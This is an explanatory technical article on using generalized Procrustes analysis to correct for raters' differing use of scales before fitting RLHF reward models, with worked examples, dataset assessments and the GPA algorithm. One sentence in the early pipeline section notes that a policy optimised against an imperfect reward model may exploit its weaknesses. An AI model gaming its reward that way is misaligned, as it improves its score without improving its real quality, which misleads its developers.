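# Generalized Procrustes analysis as a correction for rater differences before reward model training

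## How raters' scores differ and how a reward model uses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. It depends on a reward model, a second model that takes any response and returns a single number estimating how highly people would judge it. Developers fit the reward model to the judgements of many raters, who score or compare responses. Raters do not all use a rating scale the same way. Some give everything low scores, some use only the middle of the scale, and two raters may have different qualities in mind when they call a response helpful.

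One possible correction is to run generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) on raters' scores before fitting a reward model to them. GPA treats each person's table of scores as a set of points in space, then shifts, rotates and rescales the sets until they lie as close as possible to their common average. J. C. Gower published the method in 1975, and food scientists have long used it on tasting panels, whose members score the same products differently. Image researchers use it to align three or more shapes to a "mean shape", as *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment* (2019) explains.

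### From judgements to rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, they have the language model produce new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the responses that score well.

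Errors in the judgements matter because of the last step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model optimised freely against an imperfect reward model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving, so developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Developers also use reward models to select training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, but according to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

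Human feedback comes as scores or choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters never saw. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on several attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and also said which response they preferred.

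With scores, fitting a reward model is ordinary regression, in which the model predicts the number that the rater gave. With choices, the developer needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses *i* and *j* have rewards *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the chance that a rater prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

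Suppose the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the chance at 73%, so the level of the rewards is arbitrary. Doubling both raises it to 88%, so the size of the gap reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that choice, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. With the original rewards, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first response and 1.31 if the rater picked the second.

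Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and often keep ratings only as extra information about the data. Correcting scores can help only when the scores are used in training. Ratings are still useful to collect because, as Kirk and colleagues note, they can be converted into rankings later but not the reverse, and they show how strongly a person prefers one response, which a choice alone does not.

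### Four ways in which raters differ

The table shows invented scores, out of 100, from five raters who judged the same four responses. Each cell lists the helpfulness score first, then the coherence score.

| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Compared with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 / 50 | 70 / 80 | 50 / 40 | 30 / 70 | – |
| Ben | 70 / 30 | 50 / 60 | 30 / 20 | 10 / 50 | Severity: 20 points lower throughout |
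| Chloe | 66 / 58 | 62 / 64 | 58 / 56 | 54 / 62 | Spread: one fifth as wide |
| Dev | 78 / 34 | 80 / 70 | 40 / 50 | 42 / 86 | Meaning: mixes the two attributes |
| Ella | 30 / 50 | 70 / 80 | 50 / 40 | 90 / 70 | Disagreement: reverses responses 1 and 4 on helpfulness |

Ben differs from Ana only in severity, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, defines as a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. Severity does little damage when every rater scores every response, because it shifts all the responses' scores together. It does more damage when raters score different responses. If the developer had only Ben's helpfulness score for response 1 and only Ana's for response 2, both scores would be 70. A regression would treat the responses as equally helpful, although Ana and Ben agree that response 1 is 20 points better.

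Chloe ranks the responses in the same order as Ana but uses a narrower range of scores. Ana's helpfulness scores span 60 points and Chloe's span 12, so in a plain average Ana's scores have five times the influence of Chloe's. The narrow range also distorts comparisons between raters. For example, Chloe's lowest helpfulness score, 54, is higher than Ben's second-highest, 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes these habits among people who rate from 0 to 100. Some compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline, and a reward model fitted to the pooled scores matches an average that corresponds to no actual rater.

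Dev's scores are a rotation of Ana's, which is a less obvious difference. Measured from the average of 60, each of Dev's helpfulness scores equals 0.8 times Ana's helpfulness score plus 0.6 times Ana's coherence score. In Ana's table, response 1 is 30 above average on helpfulness and 10 below on coherence, and 0.8 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 18, so Dev's helpfulness score for it is 78. Dev also gives lower coherence scores to the responses that Ana found helpful, perhaps because Dev takes "coherent" to mean "short". Dev rates response 2 as more helpful than response 1, while Ana rates response 1 as more helpful. But if the two scores for each response are plotted as coordinates on a plane, every distance between responses is the same in both tables. Responses 1 and 2, for example, are 36 points apart in each. Dev has therefore seen the same similarities and differences between responses as Ana, but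 has scored them under different labels.

Real raters have many opportunities for such mixing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) observes that people who choose between responses implicitly combine helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, and that some value detailed explanations where others want a strict refusal. Some mixtures are not rotations, however. *LLM Judges as Raters* also measures halo, a correlation among one rater's sub-scores beyond what the real qualities of the work explain. A rater with a strong halo gives a likeable response high marks for everything, so the scores don't record the differences between its attributes, and a rotation can't recover them.

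Ella thinks that response 4 is the helpful one and response 1 is not. Her average and spread are identical to Ana's on both attributes, so there is no severity or narrow band to correct. There is also no rotation to undo, since responses 1 and 2 are 50 points apart in Ella's table and 36 in Ana's. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises research that attributes this sort of disagreement to ambiguity in the material, differing interpretations or differing values, rather than to mere measurement error.

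Only severity, spread and meaning are candidates for correction, because they concern how a rater reports a judgement, whereas Ella differs in the judgement itself. Developers already discard a lot of disagreement. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), they train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or down-weight contested items. HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, averaged the three most similar preference labels for each pair of responses to limit the influence of outliers. A score correction that treated Ella's verdict as an odd use of the scale would also discard disagreement, but less visibly. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also argues that many recorded judgements express no real preference, so an unusual verdict may not be worth protecting.

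These differences are much harder to tell apart in real scores. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same text, but Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which at least two people had scored an identical response to an identical prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. In another 44 cases, one person had scored the same response more than once, with an average gap of 5.8 points and a median of 1. Imprecise use of the slider therefore explains little of the difference between people, although the 5.8-point average probably understates how inconsistent individual raters are, because they usually saw the identical responses together and could give them matching scores.

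Three people gave the same greeting in PRISM scores of 24, 100 and 1. They may have disagreed about its content, because it said the assistant would keep its answers under 50 words, and a rater could reasonably dislike that. They may also have used the scale differently, since few people have strong opinions about greetings.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the problem with an optimist, who scores everything high, and a pessimist, who scores everything low. If the pessimist merely uses the slider differently, the developer should remove the difference. But the pessimist may belong to a community whose questions the models answer badly, and removing the difference would then remove the evidence of this. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate these explanations. The ambiguity hardly mattered for their purpose of ranking 21 language models, since raw and normalised scores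 produced practically the same order. That result does not carry over to a reward model, which has to score single responses and often learns about each from one person, with no other raters to average out that person's habits.

### A dataset in which raters chose their own scales

Researchers normally give raters a fixed scale and hope they use it the same way. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let raters choose the number of grades. Eight participants watched short clips of simulated robots, either an arm reaching for a target or a one-legged machine trying to hop forward, and sorted the clips into two or more grades. A participant could use 0 and 1, or 0 to 9, and could add a grade of −1 for a clip worse than any earlier one. Participants could also skip clips they were unsure about.

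The participants ended up with 4 to 12 grades each, averaging 6.22 for the arm and 6.57 for the hopper, and some used a grade for only one clip. A rating of 3 would be the highest grade on a scale from 0 to 3 but a low one on a scale from 0 to 11. Kharyal and colleagues released the ratings as given, and they warn that comparing raw values across raters may be inappropriate unless the user first normalises the ratings or makes a modelling assumption about the raters.

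They avoided that problem by training a separate reward model for each participant. Their method draws one clip from each of a participant's grades and penalises the reward model when its ranking of those clips differs from the participant's, so one participant's 3 is never compared with another's. A developer who wants a single reward model from all eight people cannot avoid the problem this way.

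This dataset would test only part of GPA. Each participant gave one overall rating per clip, so each participant's table of scores has a single column. GPA could shift and stretch that column but would have no second attribute to rotate it towards. The grades are also ordered categories, so the step from 0 to 1 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 5 to 6. No rescaling by a constant can correct this, because it changes every step by the same factor.

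### The remedies and the question

One way to handle rater differences is to rescale the scores before training. The simplest method is per-rater standardisation, which subtracts each rater's mean and divides by that rater's standard deviation. GPA is a more elaborate method of the same kind. Another approach keeps the raw scores and models each rater statistically. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates a severity for each AI judge of hate speech, and Raj fits a slope and an offset for each person. A third approach asks raters only for comparisons, in which a rater's severity cancels out.

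Some evidence suggests that raters agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by both methods. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for those from ratings. But the comparisons produced a ranking in arbitrary units, which could not be used to compare paintings across categories.

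In the invented table, standardisation is enough to bring Ben's and Chloe's scores into line with Ana's. GPA has an advantage over standardisation only for Dev's scores, and only because Dev and Ana scored the same responses on more than one attribute. Data would have to show how often real feedback includes raters like Dev, and whether GPA can correct their scores without also distorting those of raters like Ella. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of GPA as a step before reward model training, so the case for or against it has to rest on the mathematics, food scientists' experience with their panels, and recent trials of other corrections.

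## Checking whether the feedback data can be aligned

GPA estimates how a rater uses the scale by comparing their scores with other raters' scores for the same responses. Much feedback data does not allow this comparison, so a developer should check the data's structure first. Dijksterhuis and Gower (1992), in *The Interpretation of Generalized Procrustes Analysis and Allied Methods*, say that all individuals must report on the same objects, which for a reward model are responses. Individuals need not score the same attributes, or even the same number of them.

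The data must also record which rater gave each score, because GPA estimates a separate correction for each rater. Raters must have scored more than one attribute for rotation to have any effect.

### How many shared responses each rater needs

Statisticians call each rater's set of points a configuration. GPA fits each configuration to the consensus configuration, which is the average of all the configurations after alignment. With *p* attributes, the fit involves *p* shifts, one per attribute, and one scaling factor, a number that stretches or shrinks the whole configuration. It also involves a rotation, which has one angle for each pair of attributes. The number of unknowns for each rater is therefore

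$$p + \frac{p(p-1)}{2} + 1$$

With four attributes, there are 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 unknowns, for translation, rotation and scale respectively. Each shared response supplies four numbers, so three supply 12, one more than the number of unknowns.

Three responses are still too few, because three points always lie in a plane. A four-dimensional space has two more directions perpendicular to that plane, and the configuration can rotate within those two directions without moving any of the three points, so one of the six angles has no effect on the fit, however precise the scores are. A fourth response fixes the angles but not whether the configuration should be mirrored, and GPA normally allows reflections. A fifth determines that too, unless all five points lie in a three-dimensional slice of the space. In general, *p* attributes require at least *p* + 1 shared responses.

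The invented table shows what happens below that minimum. With two attributes there are four unknowns, and two responses supply four numbers. If responses 1 and 2 were the only ones both Ana and Dev had scored, a rotation would match Dev's scores for them exactly to Ana's, but so would a mirror image. The rotation gives Dev's response 4 a corrected helpfulness score of 30, which is Ana's score in the table, while the mirror image gives it 95. Since both fit the shared responses exactly, those responses provide no basis for choosing between them.

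Real scores are also noisy, and five responses leave little opportunity for the noise to average out. Suppose that each score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, that the true scores on each attribute have standard deviation *s*, and that the rater shares *N* responses with a consensus configuration free of error. A least-squares calculation then gives each rotation angle a standard error, in radians, of roughly

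$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{2N}}$$

If σ is 10 points and *s* is 20, the error is about 9 degrees with five responses, 4.5 degrees with 20 and 2.3 degrees with 80. For a response 40 points from the average, a 9-degree error would shift the corrected score by about 6 points. The random error σ also includes any real disagreement between the rater and the consensus, so it may be large.

The formula also assumes that responses vary equally in every direction, which they rarely do. Dijksterhuis and Gower analysed seven assessors' scores for eight yoghurts. The first two directions accounted for 55% and 24% of the variation in the consensus configuration, and the last two for only 2.2% and 1.1%. If the noise were the same in all directions, the rotation between the last two would be about five times as uncertain as the rotation between the first two. Eight yoghurts are also too few to separate real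 agreement from fitting. They can span seven dimensions, and alignment in seven dimensions estimates 29 unknowns per assessor from a table of at most 56 numbers, so some of the apparent agreement is bound to come from the fitting.

### Five public datasets

PRISM and HelpSteer2 contain scores for AI responses, but other datasets have more overlap between raters. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's judgements of how harmful each of 150 prompts was. The Infinity-Chat dataset, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), has 25 judgements of each example, some of them ratings and others choices between two responses. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains a large group's answers to safety questions about the same 350 chatbot conversations.

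| Dataset | Raters | Items scored | Scores for each item | Overlap | Usable for GPA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | About 68,000 responses | One overall score, 1–100; attributes for a few responses only | Very little | No |
| HelpSteer2 | Apparently not identified | Two responses per prompt | Five attributes | Several raters per response | Not without rater identities |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 prompts | One harm score, 0–100 | Complete | Shift and scaling factor only |
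| Infinity-Chat | 25 per response | 750 responses | One quality rating | 25 ratings per response | Shift and scaling factor only, if the same identifiable people recur |
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | 350 conversations | 16 safety questions: No, Yes or Unsure | Complete | Only after converting answers to numbers |

PRISM gives each rater a stable identifier and has about 49 scored responses per person. That would be ample for alignment, but people scored different responses. Kirk and colleagues found a group of 14 people who had asked whether God exists, but the replies came from a changing selection of models, so even a shared question does not guarantee a shared response. PRISM's attribute scores are no better for alignment, because participants gave them only for their favourite response to the opening prompt, and the scores bunch towards the top of the scale. The only items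 that all participants rated were survey statements, such as whether it matters that a model is factual. Those ratings partly reflect how a person uses a slider, but also what the person values.

HelpSteer2 has suitable attributes, but its public data does not appear to show who gave which score. Without rater identities, a developer cannot assemble a configuration for any rater. Raj's correction needs repeated scores from the same source, and Raj grouped PRISM's scores by rater but HelpSteer2's by prompt. Infinity-Chat has 25 ratings per response but could have the same problem. If a different 25 people rated each response, a developer could not estimate how any one of them uses the scale.

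PluriHarms has the cleanest structure because all 100 raters scored all 150 prompts. Li and colleagues had people rate prompts rather than responses partly to collect more judgements from each person. But each rater gave only one harm score per prompt, so there is nothing to rotate.

Only DICES-350 has both complete overlap and several attributes, but its answers are categories and GPA needs quantities. Dijksterhuis and Gower describe two ways to get them. The developer can assign numbers to the answers, for example 0 for No, 0.5 for Unsure and 1 for Yes, although an unsure rater may not mean "halfway to unsafe". Or the developer can measure how differently each rater answered about each pair of conversations, then use multidimensional scaling to turn those differences into distances between points. The resulting axes no longer correspond to the safety questions, so a rater's average position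 doesn't measure severity.

Experts rated more than 40% of the DICES-350 conversations benign. These would contribute little to an alignment, because a rater who answers No to every question about them puts them all at the same point. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, including people who had given every conversation the same label. GPA would have to exclude these single-label raters anyway, because their configurations are single points, which have no size or orientation.

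None of the five datasets has graded scores on several attributes from identifiable raters who judged the same responses. A developer who wants to correct the scores of someone like Dev will probably have to collect new data.

### When raters scored different subsets

Raters seldom all score everything. In DICES-990, the larger companion to DICES-350, each of 173 people judged only some of the 990 conversations. GPA can still work with such data if the subsets overlap. Bai and Bartoli (2022), in *Procrustes Analysis with Deformations*, write the problem with a marker γ for each point, which in the case of ratings equals 1 if rater *k* scored response *i* and 0 otherwise. GPA then looks for the transformations *T<sub>k</sub>* and consensus points *c<sub>i</sub>* that minimise

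$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \gamma_{ki}\,\lVert T_k(x_{ki}) - c_i \rVert^2$$

where *x<sub>ki</sub>* is the row of scores that rater *k* gave response *i*. A missing row adds nothing to the sum. The method also needs a constraint on overall size, since it could otherwise reach a perfect fit by shrinking every configuration to nothing.

Jacques Commandeur dealt with missing rows in 1991, and Jos ten Berge, Henk Kiers and Commandeur extended the method in 1993 to tables with gaps anywhere. Kiers explains the procedure in *Weighted Least Squares Fitting Using Ordinary Least Squares Algorithms* (1997). The analyst fills the gaps with arbitrary values, fits the model to the completed tables, replaces the filled-in values with the model's estimates, and repeats. Each round lowers the sum of squares over the real scores or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best one,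 so Kiers recommends running it from several starting points. The filled-in values are only predictions, and a developer who counted them as data would overstate how well the raters agree.

An R routine for this, documented in *gpa function*, uses Commandeur's algorithm and accepts tables with wholly missing rows. Albers and Gower (2010), in *A general approach to handling missing values in Procrustes analysis*, extended the approach from rotations to linear transformations in general, but their algorithm can be slow. Shin, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Estimation of missing landmarks in statistical shape analysis*, compared it with their own algorithm on macaque skulls. The results were very similar, but Albers and Gower's algorithm needed about 190 rounds of estimation, while Shin, Kim and Choi's needed about 13.

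Shin and colleagues also tested how well missing points could be recovered. They took 59 gorilla skulls with eight marked points each, deleted one or two points at a time, and estimated them from the rest. The errors were largest for two neighbouring points, one of which lay on a sharply curved edge of the skull. When both were missing, the average error for male skulls was 0.052, compared with 0.025 and 0.016 when only one was missing. Skulls are a favourable case, because gorillas of the same sex have skulls of much the same shape and at least six of the eight points always remained. In a large feedback project, a rater may have scored only a tiny fraction of the responses.

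The method assumes that one transformation describes how a rater would score any response, including those the rater never saw. Developers don't have to assign responses at random, because if a rater receives only poor responses, other people's scores can show that those responses are poor. But the estimates may be biased if raters choose what to score. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants rating robot clips could skip clips they were unsure about, so their scores may show less hesitation than a full set would have.

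No method can align groups of raters who scored no responses in common. Suppose one group scored responses 1 to 100, another scored responses 101 to 200, and no rater scored responses from both sets. The sum above then splits into two parts that share no terms. A developer could shift or rotate the second group's configurations, together with their half of the consensus, without changing any residual (the squared distance left between a rater's point and the consensus). If the second group's scores average 20 points lower, the developer cannot tell from the data whether its raters are harsher or its responses are worse.

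A single response scored by both groups would determine the shift between the groups' scores but not the rotation. With four attributes, the groups need at least five responses in common, or a rater who scored at least five from each group's set. If only one such rater connects the groups, that rater's errors affect every comparison between them.

### A common calibration set

The simplest way to guarantee overlap is to have every rater score the same small set of responses. The developer runs GPA on this calibration set alone, then applies each rater's transformation to the rest of that rater's scores. Arbour's *Procrustes superimposition of landmark datasets with some missing values* describes a similar routine for anatomical data. It builds a consensus from the complete specimens, then fits each incomplete specimen to it. Raj's method also estimates a correction from some of a person's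 scores and applies it to others, but it estimates the correction by comparing the first group of scores with a reward model's predictions instead of with other people's scores.

If rater *k* gives a new response the row of scores *x*, the corrected row is

$$x' = \rho_k\,(x - m_k)\,H_k + m$$

where *m<sub>k</sub>* contains the rater's average scores on the calibration set, *H<sub>k</sub>* is the rotation, ρ<sub>k</sub> is the scaling factor and *m* contains the averages of all raters on the set. Suppose the four responses in the invented table were the calibration set and Ana's scores were the consensus. Dev's averages are 60 and 60, as are Ana's, and Dev's scaling factor is 1. If Dev then gives a new response 80 for helpfulness and 50 for coherence, the corrected scores are 82 and 64.

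*m<sub>k</sub>* should come from the calibration set, not from all the rater's scores. If Ben later receives a batch of poor responses, his overall average will fall because the responses are worse, and subtracting that average would make them look ordinary. Subtracting his calibration average removes only his severity.

Calibration takes raters' time. PRISM's participants scored about 49 responses each, so 20 calibration responses would have been two-fifths of that workload. That time is easier to justify for raters who will score hundreds of responses.

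The calibration responses need to differ clearly in quality. If they are all excellent, raters score them all near the top and the configurations shrink towards a point. In the earlier example, reducing the standard deviation of the true scores from 20 points to 5 would raise the error in the angle from 4.5 to 18 degrees, even with 20 responses. The set also needs responses of middling quality, because a harsh rater and a lenient one may both give 100 to a perfect response and 0 to a terrible one, and differ only on those in between.

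The attributes also have to vary separately. If every helpful response in the set is also correct, coherent and concise, the points lie close to a line and the scores cannot determine a rotation around that line. The set should therefore include responses that are fluent but wrong, or correct but badly organised. Developers could write these deliberately. Li and colleagues did something similar with prompts. They had a language model produce 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 that matched a planned distribution of harm levels and topics. The intended harm levels correlated at only 0.59 with people's ratings, so a developer should test the set on a few raters before relying on it.

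PluriHarms's focus on borderline prompts would be harmful in a calibration set. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed for 84% of the prompts to come from the middle five of their 11 harm levels, where borderline cases are common. GPA may mistake such disagreement for an odd use of the scale, because it takes the closest match available even when none is exact. For example, Ella disagrees with Ana about which responses are helpful. If GPA fits Ella's table to Ana's, the total squared distance between them falls from 7,200 to about 560, mainly because a reflection reverses Ella's helpfulness scores. Response 1, which Ella scored 30, ends up with 86.

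Forbidding reflections would help, but the best rotation still removes more than half of the squared distance. A larger calibration set would protect Ella if she disagreed with the others about only a few responses, because no single transformation could then remove the disagreement. It would not protect a rater who consistently values the opposite of what everyone else values. The safest calibration responses are therefore of middling quality overall but have faults anyone can see, such as a wrong date or a missing step.

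A calibration set that covers too narrow a range of scores leads to larger errors when raters later score responses outside that range. If the scaling factor is off by 10%, a response 15 points from the average shifts by 1.5 points, but one 60 points away shifts by 6. A narrow range of subjects is also risky. Someone who judges recipes leniently may be strict about medical advice, and a calibration set of recipes would not reveal this.

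Developers can check some of this by including the same response twice. Dijksterhuis and Gower's panel unknowingly tasted one yoghurt under two labels, and the two samples were close together in the consensus. A rater's two scores for a repeated response give a direct estimate of that rater's inconsistency, if the copies are far enough apart that the rater doesn't recognise the second. Spreading the calibration responses through the job, instead of putting them all at the start, would also show whether a rater's standards drift.

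## Running the analysis step by step

With more than two raters, no formula gives all of GPA's shifts, rotations and scaling factors at once, so the computer starts from a rough alignment and improves it in rounds.

### What GPA minimises

Gower (1975), in *Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, shows that the best shifts move every table to the same centre, whatever the rotations and scaling factors are. A developer can therefore subtract each rater's average on each attribute at the start and then ignore the shifts.

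Let *X<sub>k</sub>* be rater *k*'s centred table, with a row for each shared response and a column for each attribute, and let *K* be the number of raters. GPA multiplies the table by a scaling factor ρ<sub>k</sub> and by a matrix *H<sub>k</sub>* that rotates or mirrors the points. It looks for the factors and matrices that minimise the total residual:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \rho_k X_k H_k - C\rVert^2, \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k X_k H_k$$

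Here *C* is the consensus configuration, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. Each *H<sub>k</sub>* must be orthogonal, so it leaves the distances between a rater's points unchanged.

Without a constraint on overall size, setting every scaling factor to zero would collapse all the tables to a single point and leave no residual. Even dividing all the factors by ten would divide the residual by 100, although the raters would agree no better than before. Gower therefore requires the total sum of squares to stay the same:

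$$\sum_{k}\rho_k^2\,\lVert X_k\rVert^2 = \sum_{k}\lVert X_k\rVert^2$$

Some tables can then shrink only if others grow.

Holding one rater's factor at 1 would also prevent the collapse, but the result would depend on which rater the developer chose, whereas Gower's condition treats all raters alike. Suppose two tables have sums of squares of 20 and 5 and still don't match perfectly after rotation, so the products of their matching entries add up to 6. The least-squares factor for fitting the smaller table to the larger is 6/5 = 1.2. The factor for fitting the larger to the smaller is 6/20 = 0.3, well below the 1/1.2 = 0.83 needed for the two to be consistent. Least squares shrinks whichever table it is fitting, because a smaller table adds less error where the two don't match.

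The condition also means that minimizing the residual maximizes the consensus's sum of squares, because the fixed total equals the residual plus *K* times that sum. When two raters' points for a response lie in opposite directions, they cancel in the average, and the consensus shrinks.

### The loop

Gower's procedure has seven steps:

1. Subtract each rater's average on each attribute from that rater's scores.
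2. Build a first consensus. Start with the first rater's table, rotate the second rater's table to fit it, and average the two. Rotate the third table to fit that average, and continue through the panel.
3. Rotate each table to fit the current consensus.
4. Replace the consensus with the average of the rotated tables.
5. Recalculate the scaling factors, rescale the tables and update the consensus again.
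6. Compare the residual with its value one round earlier. If it has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, go back to step 3.
7. Rotate all the tables together, so that the first axis of the consensus points in the direction in which the responses differ most, the second in the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal axes.

Step 3 relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>. *U* and *V* are orthogonal, and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For each rater, the computer multiplies the transposed table by the consensus, decomposes the result and leaves out Σ:

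$$X_k^\top C = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad H_k = UV^\top$$

With four attributes, the matrix to decompose is 4 by 4, however many responses there are. The method works because the squared distance between a rotated table and the consensus equals the two tables' sums of squares minus twice the sum of the products of their matching entries. Rotation changes only the sum of products, which is largest when *H<sub>k</sub>* is *UV*<sup>⊤</sup>.

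For step 5, Gower used an update that approaches the best scaling factors gradually. Ten Berge (1977), in *Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation for Two or More Matrices*, called this step incorrect and gave an exact solution for any given set of rotations. It starts from a similarity for each pair of raters *k* and *l*:

$$\varphi_{kl} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\left(H_k^\top X_k^\top X_l H_l\right)}{\lVert X_k\rVert\,\lVert X_l\rVert}$$

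The numerator is the sum of the products of the two rotated tables' matching entries. The similarity behaves like a correlation and equals 1 when the tables differ only in size. The computer puts the similarities into a *K* by *K* matrix and finds the eigenvector *q* with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length 1. The factors are then

$$\rho_k = q_k\sqrt{\frac{\sum_l \lVert X_l\rVert^2}{\lVert X_k\rVert^2}}$$

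The square root enlarges the tables of raters who use a narrow range of scores, and *q<sub>k</sub>* lowers the scaling factor of a rater who agrees poorly with the rest.

The exact tolerance in step 6 matters little if it is small. Gower first rescaled the data so that the total sum of squares equalled the number of raters, and stopped when the residual fell by less than 0.0001 in a round. This total grows with the number of raters, so a large panel would need a looser tolerance than a small one. The statistical package Genstat automatically multiplies the tolerance by the number of configurations, according to VSNi's *Generalized Procrustes options*.

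Step 7 exists because the solution is not unique. If a developer applies the same rotation to all the aligned tables and the consensus, no distance changes, so the fit is equally good. Andreella and Finos (2020) prove this in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* and explain why it causes trouble outside geometry. Someone aligning physical shapes can pick whichever viewpoint gives the clearest picture, but when the columns have meanings, every rotation changes the interpretation. After step 7, the first column of the consensus holds the mixture of attributes that best separates the responses, instead of helpfulness. Principal axes are useful for plotting, but a developer who wants corrected scores on the original attributes should leave out this step or reverse it.

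### Two raters with the attributes swapped

In this invented example, two raters have scored responses A to D on two attributes, and the table gives their centred scores. Rater 2 sees the same differences between the responses as rater 1 but swaps the two attributes and uses half the range.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average after standardising each column | GPA consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
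| A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.58, 0.79) |
| B | (2, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.58, −0.79) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1.58, 0.79) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.58, −0.79) |

Standardising turns rater 1's scores for B into (1, −1) and rater 2's into (−1, 1), which average to zero. C's scores also average to zero. A reward model trained on the averages would learn that B and C are identical, although both raters scored them as far apart as any two responses.

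GPA begins with rater 1's table as the consensus. Multiplying rater 2's transposed table by it gives

$$X_2^\top X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large entry, 8, shows that rater 2's second attribute moves with rater 1's first. The 2 shows that rater 2's first attribute moves with rater 1's second. The zeros show that attributes with the same label have nothing in common. The singular values are 8 and 2, and leaving them out gives

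$$H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two columns. Rater 2's scores become (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), which are half of rater 1's.

The raters' tables now differ only in size. Their sums of squares are 20 and 5, a total of 25, so each must be scaled to 12.5. The scaling factors are therefore √(12.5/20) ≈ 0.79 for rater 1 and √(12.5/5) ≈ 1.58 for rater 2. After scaling, both raters' tables match the consensus in the last column of the table. The residual was 12.5 after centring, 2.5 after the swap and zero after scaling, so another round would change nothing.

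Even after the match, two raters' scores are not enough to determine which rater used the labels correctly. GPA kept rater 1's labels only because rater 1 came first. If it had started from rater 2's table, response A would have ended up at (0.79, 1.58) instead of (1.58, 0.79), but the residual and the distances between responses would have been the same.

The swap is also a reflection. It mirrors the points across the diagonal line where the two attributes are equal, and no rotation in the plane has the same effect. If the developer forbids reflections, the best available matrix rotates rater 2's table by 90 degrees. The first axis then matches rater 1's, but the second is reversed, so A's scores become (1, −0.5) instead of (1, 0.5). The scaling factors are the same as before, but the residual is now 5 out of 25. The raters' scores on the second axis cancel in the consensus, which puts A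 and B at (1.58, 0) and C and D at (−1.58, 0). Forbidding reflections therefore causes the same kind of loss as standardising, but for different pairs of responses.

### Whether the loop finds the best alignment

No step can raise the residual. Each rotation minimizes the sum of squared distances to the current consensus, and moving the consensus to the new average reduces that sum or leaves it unchanged. Since the residual cannot fall below zero, it must converge. Gower noted that this does not prove that the configurations converge, though they did in practice. Andreella and Finos credit Groisser with proving in 2005 that the algorithm converges.

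However, it can converge to an alignment that is not the best. Ten Berge constructed four tables that show how. Tables 1 and 4 agree, tables 2 and 3 agree, and tables 1 and 2 are opposed. Reversing table 2 would align it with table 1 but set it against table 3, so total agreement would not improve, and no other single reversal helps either. Reversing tables 2 and 3 together would triple the total agreement, but the procedure cannot do this because it moves one table at a time. A similar problem could arise in feedback data if two teams had used a scale in opposite directions and only a few raters linked them.

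Some of these failures are avoidable. Gower's loop fits each rater's table to a consensus that includes that table, which biases the rotation towards the table's current position. Suppose two raters score a single attribute with equal spread and their scores correlate at −0.5. Reversing one rater's scores would change the correlation to +0.5. But each rater's scores correlate positively with the average of the two, because that average contains them, so the loop reverses neither. Gower's step 2 prevents this with two raters because it fits the second directly to the first, but it doesn't guarantee the same with more raters.

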